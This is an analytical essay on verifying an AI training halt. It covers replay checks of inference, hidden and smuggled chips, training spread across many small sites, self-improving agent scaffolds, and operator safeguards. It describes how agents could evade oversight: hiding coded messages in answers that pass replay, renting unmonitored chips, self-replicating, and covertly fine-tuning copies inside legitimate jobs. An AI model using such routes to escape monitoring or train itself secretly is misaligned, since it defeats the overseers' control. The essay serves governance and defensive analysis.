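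An agent can also hide a message in its own answers. Rinberg and colleagues detect a tampered server by checking whether its words differ from what the model would have written. They explicitly exclude models that leak information as part of their normal behaviour. If the approved model itself puts a coded message in an answer, a rerun will produce the same message and the check will pass.

For an honest operator, replay is most useful against an agent that has broken into the inference servers and swapped the model or altered its outputs. Rinberg and colleagues designed their system for a company defending itself against such an agent. The system requires that the intruder can't edit the logs or predict which samples will be checked, so the operator would have to keep its own agents away from the logs and the sampling process.

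### The objection from secrecy

Replay requires companies to keep data that some customers have asked them not to keep, a problem that Baker, Kulp and colleagues raise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Some AI companies offer to store nothing from a customer's conversations. Keeping prompts for verification would break that promise, and the stored prompts could leak. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate that storage adds only about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference.

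They suggest exempting anyone who owns only a small amount of data and accepting that person's word instead. This would protect most individuals, but the exemption could also cover the LoRA run, which needs only 40 megabytes of text.

Hashing partly addresses the objection that critics of Plan A raise to readable taps, because under MIRI's design no foreign inspector reads the traffic. But the conversations still have to be stored somewhere, and the operator's own government could presumably demand them.

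Replay also puts companies' secrets at risk, because the replay machines handle model weights and code, and one of those machines belongs to the verifier. The verifier's machine could leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so MIRI wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. Such a limit would work well, because leaking a one-page description of a new training method would take about 24,000 faults, too many to go unnoticed.

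Radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply are more dangerous. At one kilobit a second, they would leak the same page in 24 seconds, although a trillion-weight model would take centuries. MIRI replies that the replay machines might fill only three racks, so the operator can shield and guard them far more strictly than a whole datacentre. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests that the operator could recompute the outputs inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator could supply zero-knowledge proofs.

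Another option is to have the chip certify what it ran. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the code inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that AI companies hardly offer this for inference. Google and Amazon have the underlying technology but don't provide it through their main services for running models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. MIRI's draft doesn't rely on such certificates, because trusting them means trusting the company that made the chip. China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's certificates about an American datacentre, though an American regulator might.

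## Could the training happen on chips that nobody monitors?

Power readings, bandwidth caps and replay only work on chips that somebody is already monitoring. An agent in a monitored datacentre could avoid all three by having the training done on unmonitored chips. A bandwidth cap wouldn't stop this, because the instructions for a small training job take up a few kilobytes and the outside machine can download an open-weight model and public data by itself. Replay wouldn't stop it either, because the approved model did write the instructions.

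The agent would need money or somebody's login details, a provider willing to rent it chips, and a connection to the outside. Money is probably the smallest obstacle. In 2025 an H100 cost roughly $2 to $4 an hour on the cheaper rental services, so 100 chip-hours would cost a few hundred dollars. Agents also have more access to money than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* looked at more than 1,000 finance-related interfaces that connect agents to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents make transactions instead of just reading data.

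Finding a provider would be harder under an inference-only regime than it is now. A company that rents out AI chips almost always has more than sixteen H100s' worth, so the draft treaty would put its chips in monitored sites. The remaining unmonitored chips would be in small private clusters, such as a university lab's, or hidden by a state. An honest operator can also limit which outside addresses its agents can reach, although ROME and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both got connections that nobody had meant to give them.

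### Tests of agents acquiring computers

AISI introduced RepliBench in 2025 to test the skills an agent would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. An agent setting up a training run elsewhere would need many of the same skills. AISI reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The best models were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

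AISI points out that the tasks simplify what an agent would face in reality. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, though that finding predates the Hugging Face attack.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a newer test by the research group Palisade. The agents had to break into a machine, obtain a model's weights and get a working copy to respond. Leaving out the attempts that an agent refused, the results were:

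| Model | Obtained the weights | Got the copy to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, which lowered its overall success rate to 15 per cent. Live in the Future, a website that covered the study, reports an overall rise from 6 to 81 per cent, so at least one other model must have done far better than those in the table.

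The last column matters most for covert training, because a machine that can run a model has nearly enough memory to fine-tune it with LoRA. But Palisade told the agents to replicate, approved their commands automatically and left the target machines without intrusion-prevention systems. The targets also had suitable chips, which an agent would otherwise have to find. Success rates against well-defended machines would be much lower. Claude and GPT agents also can't read their own weights, so they were presumably copying some other model.

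### How many chips would stay hidden

A cheating operator can set chips aside before the monitoring starts. Most of the world's AI chips would be hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To find the rest, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacentres, because few companies make the chips.

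The AI Futures Project's estimate relies on both of these facts. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that giant datacentres use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and that sales records from companies like Nvidia should show where the other chips went. According to the detailed version, quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80 per cent interval, with 0.1 per cent at the optimistic end, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

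Joshua Clymer assumes 5 per cent in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, based on intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden tanks, warheads and similar things, which had a median error of about 15 per cent. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would still be hard to know whether China had diverted 5 per cent of its computing power.

These estimates are closer than they look, because Clymer's 5 per cent is a share of one country's or developer's chips, while the AI Futures Project's range is a share of the world's. If a country owned a tenth of the world's chips and hid 5 per cent of its own, it would be hiding 0.5 per cent of the world's total, well within the AI Futures Project's range. To hide 1.4 per cent of the world's total, it would have to hide 14 per cent of its own.

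Chip smuggling makes me doubt that sales records could account for nearly all of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Smuggled chips are the ones an American inspector would have the most trouble tracing, though they aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government.

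But old chips matter less as the total grows. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The 660,000 would be 0.3 per cent of that, though smuggling after 2025 would raise that share. A halt that began sooner would leave a larger share hidden.

The share of chips that are hidden also limits how much monitoring can reduce total training. If 0.1 per cent of chips are hidden, slowing training on the monitored chips about 1,000-fold leaves both groups doing equal amounts of training, and slowing it further gains little. If 5 per cent are hidden, the two groups do equal amounts after a slowdown of only about 20-fold.

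Even a small share could be a lot of computing power. At the rate used earlier, 1.5 million H100s working together would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One of the plan's authors explains in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* that new algorithms leak to hidden projects but chips don't, so Plan A lets computing power grow and tightly restricts algorithmic progress.

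Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode on Plan A, likewise write that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. That is reasonable once open training resumes, but open projects make no progress during a complete halt.

### Why sixteen chips, and why a memory limit

The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to sixteen H100s so that ordinary people don't break it by accident. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are networked to work together, or have connections between machines that add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this is slower than the links AI developers normally use but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacentre.

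That reasoning assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training. They are now fast enough with the low-communication methods behind Covenant-72B. Rahman's simulated evader uses 100 megabits a second, 1/250 of the limit. The treaty's wording still forbids such a network because its chips work together, but an inspector who found one site might not be able to prove that it was part of a network.

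Rahman's work led MIRI to add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. Without that limit, an evader could use fifty A100s, which have about the same computing power as sixteen H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Each site normally holds a whole copy of the model, so the limit reduces the largest model that fits at one site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion.

An evader then has to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation, or split one copy across several sites and accept the losses from sending intermediate results over the internet. Rahman estimates this takes about five times as many sites for the same quality and adds about 50 per cent to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the cost nearly doubles.

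### Training spread over many small sites

Rahman's simulation gives an evader two years, on the assumption that a longer run would be overtaken by a later one using better chips and methods. At today's pace of progress, the sensible maximum is about four and a half months, but under the treaty progress would be slower. The cheapest set-ups without the memory limit are:

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Ideal run of equal quality |
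|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 101 | $91.3 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The 34 sites in the second row perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They lose 63 per cent of it, mainly because each copy of the model trains on different text, and averaging the copies' changes works less well than training one copy on all the text. The remaining 10²⁵ FLOP is used to train a model of 160 billion weights, which has to train on seven times the ideal amount of text for its size. In one datacentre, a larger model could reach the same quality with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

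These losses grow quickly. The last row costs about 120 times as much as the second but is equivalent to an ideal run only about three times as large. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for models that are only slightly too small, and the biggest networks are far larger than any in published experiments. Still, if the simulation is roughly right, small sites could break the treaty's ceiling cheaply, but using them to reach the frontier would be very expensive.

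MIRI expects whistleblowers and inspectors to expose these networks, partly because a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians to visit them. That reason doesn't apply to the network in the first row, because a handful of people could run its two sites.

The sites' electricity use may reveal them. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) argues that most sites this small could be detected this way, although Rahman expected them to escape. Sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. In a precedent from British Columbia, the power company searched for illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity and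 cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 of these farms at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a sixteen-chip site.

An evader could hide a site behind the electricity meter of a factory that uses far more power. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts, and Parshall finds that many scenarios would need about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year. Larger networks would take far fewer visits to detect. If an evader had two sites and inspectors chose hosts at random, they would have to visit 78 per cent of the hosts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site. With 34 sites they would have to visit about 8 per cent, and with 170 less than 2 per cent. The best argument for the memory limit is that it multiplies the number of sites by five, which helps inspectors more than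 the 50 per cent rise in cost deters a rich evader.

Regulators could also lower the sixteen-chip threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. There also isn't much room to lower it, because by Parshall's figures one standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips already equals about eighteen H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade.

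### What the thresholds let through

All these thresholds are meant to stop anyone from secretly building a frontier model. They let small runs through, and the draft treaty deliberately allows runs below its reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. A fine-tuning run on a single H100 would draw about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, less than half the average load at which Sacramento's power company flagged customers for the police.

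This gap is of limited use to an agent trying to become more capable. An agent running on a closed model doesn't have its own weights, and a small training run would probably do little to improve the general ability of a strong open model. The largest models may also exceed the memory limit. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, well over the limit, although a version compressed to one byte per weight would fit.

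Small runs matter more for particular skills and for behaviour. AISI found that small open models trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones at it. An agent could also train a copy of an open model to keep pursuing some goal, then run that copy on the same unmonitored chips, where no list of approved models applies. A strict inference-only rule would forbid this, but nobody would be checking whether the agent complied.

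An agent would have to keep control of a full sixteen-chip cluster for about half a year to reach the treaty's ceiling for further training. Keeping access to machines was one of the things models did worst in AISI's 2025 tests. Palisade's newer results show that agents have become better at getting a copy running, but they don't show how long agents could keep the copy running if the machine's owner wanted the machine back.

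## Could agents speed up AI progress without breaking the rule?

An agent can help AI advance without hidden chips, because much of the work of improving AI systems is inference. An approved model can rewrite the software around it, keep notes on what worked, search for better prompts, write training data, and design algorithms for somebody to use later. None of this changes a weight, so a strict inference-only rule permits all of it. How much this work could advance AI depends largely on which improvements an agent can test without training anything.

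### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with fixed weights, and started with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the result on programming problems and added it to the archive if the new version could still edit code.

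The best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20 per cent at the start. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were fairly mundane. For example, the agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, the gains soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

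The evolved scaffold also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. Scaffold improvements made with one approved model can therefore carry over to the next.

These gains look larger than they are because the starting scaffold was deliberately bare. The best agent did about as well as the best human-built open-source agent, and worse than the leading closed ones. So over about two weeks, the system mostly caught up with existing engineering.

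Later systems leave less of the process fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own scaffold during a task. According to *SIA* (2026), Hyperagents can also rewrite the rules it uses to edit itself. In a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang, a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This worked better than more structured procedures for a strong model, but worse for a medium-strength one.

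*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites that experiment and argues that fixed weights impose a ceiling. If a quality score can't exceed 1 and an agent starts at 0.4, its later gains can total at most 0.6, so they must eventually shrink. A better scaffold can bring the agent closer to its model's ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires different weights. The arithmetic is sound, but the paper assumes that each model has a ceiling, and nobody knows how far today's models are below theirs.

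Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. Its average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, because the easiest problems were solved first and people's edits tail off in a similar way. The researchers propose a better experiment that would keep the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they haven't run it.

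### Searching for algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs instead of scaffolds. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search builds on the best ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's datacentres, which freed 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's main model, by an average of 23 per cent.

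The second result is a direct case of inference speeding up later training, but the gain is modest. Even if the whole training run became 23 per cent faster, that would equal about six weeks of algorithmic progress at the sixfold yearly rate discussed below.

AlphaEvolve could test both programs by running them and measuring the result. Many ideas in AI research can't be tested this way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe has to be trained before its performance can be measured, so a strict ban on training would have stopped this search, even though the model proposing the designs had fixed weights. People also had to debug the process between runs, partly because designs that did well on the score being optimised did worse on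 new data.

### Training while answering

Test-time training is the borderline case. The model makes a small update to its weights using material related to a question, then answers the question with the updated weights. The operator may discard the update afterwards.

This is training under any definition based on changing weights, including the one in the draft treaty. But it can take very little compute. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, using the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. That is a little over a second on one H100, which a classifier using power readings from 30-second windows could easily miss.

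If the model returns to its approved weights after every answer, updates can't accumulate. An inspector could also reproduce each update from the approved weights and a short input, so it would pass the compartmentalisation test that Reuter and colleagues propose. If the operator keeps the update and the next answer adds to it, the result is ordinary fine-tuning done in small steps. A regulator could reasonably allow temporary updates and forbid lasting ones, but would then have to verify each reset.

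An agent can get some of the benefit of training without breaking the rule by writing what it has learned in a file and reading it before the next task. The file is limited by how much text the model can read and use at once, but it is much easier to inspect than altered weights.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed would catch test-time training but miss a rewritten scaffold. Safety frameworks have a similar gap. They mostly call for a new assessment after training, so an agent could become noticeably more capable without training and not trigger one.

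### How quickly a compute limit would become outdated

Better training algorithms are a bigger threat to a halt than better scaffolds, because they reduce the computation needed to build a new model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and uses it to estimate how quickly that computation falls. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the training computation needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year.

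Suppose a hidden project can use 1 per cent of the computation that goes into a frontier model today. To match that model, it needs algorithms 100 times as efficient:

6ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 6 = 4.61 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years

The answer changes a good deal with the rate of progress and the size of the hidden budget:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | With 5% of today's computation | With 1% | With 0.1% |
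|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The draft treaty relies on the threefold rate, which comes from data on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training. A commenter on that essay objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. Without them, the commenter expects a figure close to earlier estimates. The objection is persuasive if the question is how fast the best algorithms improve, so sixfold seems a better basis for planning than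 60-fold.

One per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run is 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling for new models. With gains of sixfold a year, a legal model at that ceiling could match today's frontier after 2.6 years, and a model small enough to need no reporting could do so after 5.1 years. An agent with 100 diverted chip-hours could do so after about 7.5 years, compared with twelve years at the threefold rate.

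Training a frontier model may already take less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on counting computation, because hidden chips could become dangerous sooner than planners assumed. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it only affects how soon hidden chips could become dangerous.

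Lowering the limit helps for a while. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that since June Anthropic has recommended applying rules for large developers from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. With sixfold gains each year, a tenfold cut like this offsets only about 1.3 years of progress.

### Would the gains continue without experiments?

All of these dates assume that algorithms keep improving at their recent pace during a halt. But companies kept buying chips in those recent years and used many of them for experiments.

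Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, which seems at first to support the assumption. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, so ability can grow without larger pre-training runs.

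However, reinforcement learning is still training, and Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can still train its final model cheaply because it has already spent a great deal on finding out how. The Claude figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve if nobody could run experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, that allows a rough estimate:

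progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour includes the work of agents as well as people. Suppose a hidden project has as much labour as a leading company today but only 1 per cent as many chips for experiments. The second factor is then 0.01^0.45, or about 0.13, so the project advances at about an eighth of the normal speed. It would take about 20 years to make the hundredfold gain, instead of 2.6.

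More agents could shorten the project. With ten times the labour, it would take nearly six years, and with 43 times the labour it would be back to 2.6 years. An inference-only regime does not limit this, because it leaves the agents running. If an operator can assign many of them to secret research, the ban on training loses much of its effect in this model.

The result depends on how far labour can replace experiments. The formula allows unlimited replacement as long as there are some chips, which is implausible when there are very few. It also treats all labour as equally good, although agents have so far been much better at running experiments than at choosing them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But they assume that link, so their result can't show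 whether it exists.

Evidence from inside the companies is hard to use. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

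### What small experiments can reveal

A hidden project could test its ideas on small models, but some ideas only become worthwhile in large ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with the design it replaced. At the scale of its introduction in 2017, the extrapolated factor is about 91.

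Even the smallest of those tests would have shown that the transformer was worth pursuing. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some methods whose benefits depend on scale helped little in small tests, or made results worse. A project that could run only small tests would therefore discard some of the best ideas.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is probably minor for a company whose compute stays constant. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, so growth in compute between measurements inflates the figures only a little. In an example with invented numbers, holding compute constant lowers the gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. The problem is worse for a hidden project because its compute would be a hundredth of what the frontier uses, and some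 methods developed at the frontier would lose much of their advantage at that scale.

Research on training data may suffer less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and public training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. Agents can filter existing text and write new text without training anything, so they can work on data more easily than on methods. But most of the gains from data didn't come from text that agents had written, and telling good data from bad still required training runs.

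Even the largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold and would take about seven hours on one H100 at the rate used earlier. An ordinary user could legally repeat the runs under the treaty, but not under a strict ban.

This weakens the argument that agents could spend a long halt designing algorithms that make every limit ineffective. Without tests, they would mostly accumulate guesses. Zhang and colleagues gave up on proving in advance that a change to a scaffold would help, because such proofs are impossible in practice, and a new training method is usually harder to judge than a scaffold change such as a new editing tool. But agents could easily store their untested designs. If the halt ended, or a state found a few thousand unmonitored chips, researchers could immediately start testing years of accumulated designs.

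### Restricting research as well as training

The draft treaty would forbid large training runs and research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they fear that steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of progress, and another such invention might come with little warning.

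Inspectors would treat any unapproved method found in permitted training as evidence of forbidden research. Unlike interviews with researchers, this check should work even if agents did the research, but it wouldn't reveal a design that nobody had used yet.

The burden falls mainly on scientists. Governments would track people with the relevant skills and question them about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an unregulated race would concentrate power even more. The treaty exempts narrow applications, but some research is hard to classify. A faster routine for multiplying matrices, like the one AlphaEvolve found, can help a weather forecaster as much as an AI developer.

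Tadepalli favours limiting the chips available for research instead, which would interfere less with what people may think and publish. A strict inference-only rule already limits the chips available for AI training experiments, while the draft treaty leaves small experiments unrestricted. Tightening the treaty would slow research more, but it would also restrict students, hospitals and small companies that train modest models for ordinary purposes.

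### Watching what people use inference for

To enforce a research ban on agents, somebody would have to examine what the agents are doing. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid such invasive controls by halting AI early enough.

In MIRI's example, a large datacentre answers 17 billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand would produce 17 million false alarms a day, and each would expose part of someone's conversation or code to a reviewer. Many of the flagged requests would come from programmers with legitimate reasons to ask about machine learning. A determined operator could also evade the filter by dividing a research project into pieces that look like routine programming.

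Checking scaffolds, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend, requires less reading of conversations. An auditor could look for agents that keep adding to their own tools and retest them when they do. But developers change their agents' tools all the time, so requiring approval for each change would slow a lot of ordinary software work.

Company-wide measurements would intrude least on customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. If a company reported them honestly, these figures could show its research speeding up during a halt. A cheating company could disguise research as customer work unless outside evaluators had access to the underlying records.

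IFP suggests slowing only the kinds of automated research that pass a carefully chosen danger threshold, and encouraging companies to move chips and staff to safety research, applications, or inference for customers. This would protect most legitimate uses of AI. The proposal would restrict agents less than it seems to, because customers' agents can do research too. IFP is also uncertain how much automation has sped up AI so far. As of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster progress, but Epoch AI's independent ones didn't.

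### Sharing research openly

Plan A would let companies continue some research but make them share it. A post by a METR employee on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports this idea. Anyone could see what an AI company's researchers see, including training code and results, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected, even from the researchers.

The main advantage of open research is that outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask. When METR assessed the leading companies, it had to justify its questions beforehand, and the companies could redact their answers. If research were open, rival scientists could notice a dangerous method early and ask governments to ban it. The post acknowledges that companies would lose nearly all of their valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

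Customers would keep more privacy than under inference monitoring, but openness wouldn't reveal everything agents discover. If an agent finds a better training method while working for a private customer, the discovery may exist only in that customer's files. And if agents produce research much faster than people can read it, publishing it all won't ensure that anyone notices the dangerous parts.

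Hidden projects could also read the published research, though Plan A relies on them having too few chips to make much use of it. Publishing is riskiest for methods that make small training runs more powerful, since a hidden project could use them immediately, and less risky for methods that only help in very large runs.

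## What can an honest operator do about its own agents?

An operator that wants to obey an inference-only rule has an easier job than a verifier checking a rival state. It owns the machines, so it can limit what its agents reach and shut them down without asking anyone. It can also read its own logs without hashes or sealed replay machines. Many logs already exist. AI Frontiers points out that AI companies constantly save records of experiments and submitted jobs to track computing use, and that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

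Mistakes also do less harm here, because an operator that stops a legitimate job loses some chip time, while a false accusation between states could end a treaty.

### Many agents with good reasons to use chips

The main difficulty is the number of agents. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, mentions a group of 10,000 agents that the company put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Nobody can follow what each of them does. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows the scale of a search after the fact. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all.

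Agents also have legitimate reasons to write code and use AI chips. Under an inference-only rule, an operator would still test its models, repair the software that serves them and do safety research. Many of these jobs resemble the start of a training run, because they load a model, feed it a dataset and save the results.

So AI has to do most of the reviewing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work, including defending against other models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't reveal what share of its total compute that is.

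Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. In practice, people can review only what the AI flags, and they also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's automated checks flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives and the tasks stayed in use.

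### Five ordinary measures

An operator can't easily keep data and working code from an agent whose job is programming, but it can do more to limit the other things covert training requires: chips, weights, time, somewhere to run the result, and secrecy.

The most direct measure is to run the agents' programs on separate machines, as Lucid proposes, so that the agents can't reach chips capable of training models. They could then train only slowly, on an ordinary processor. Agents that maintain the inference software or study a model's internal activity would still need closer access to the chips.

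An operator can also assign every chip-hour to a named job and a named person. An agent then can't use idle chips unnoticed or leave a program running after its task has ended, so it has no unclaimed time for a hidden training run. The operator also knows whom to ask when something looks odd.

The operator can also allow its chips to load only approved weights. Before a model starts, the system checks a hash of its weight file against a list, so a secretly trained model can't run on the operator's machines. The same check would stop an agent from loading an open model that it had downloaded to train. The check has to cover LoRA files as well. The list would be a nuisance to keep up to date at an AI company today, because researchers produce new checkpoints all the time, but it would rarely change under a training ban.

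An operator can make unauthorized training harder to hide by sending logs to a separate system that lets agents add entries but not edit or delete them. This doesn't prevent training, but without it the operator might have only the agent's own account of what happened.

Finally, the operator can require a person to approve large jobs, which limits how much computation an agent can use unnoticed. The right threshold depends on how many requests people can read properly. A fleet of 200,000 chips provides 4.8 million chip-hours a day. If approval starts at 7,000 chip-hours, roughly the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty requires a report, at most about 690 jobs a day would need it. If it starts at 100 chip-hours, as many as 48,000 could, and people would soon approve them without reading them.

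AI Frontiers proposes a similar approach for inspectors, who would start with the jobs that use the most compute. This is a sensible way to prevent the training of a new frontier model, but the other four measures would have to cover small training runs.

### A three-hour run inside a testing job

Suppose an agent has eight H100s to test an approved model with 8 billion weights. A named person requested the job for a genuine purpose, and similar tests have taken about 12 hours. During the job, the agent also spends three hours fine-tuning a copy of the model. In that time, it could train on about 90 million tokens using one chip, or about 720 million using all eight.

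| What the operator checks | Training on all eight chips | Training on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Job and person | Everything in order | Everything in order |
| Length of the job | 15 hours instead of 12 | About 22 minutes longer |
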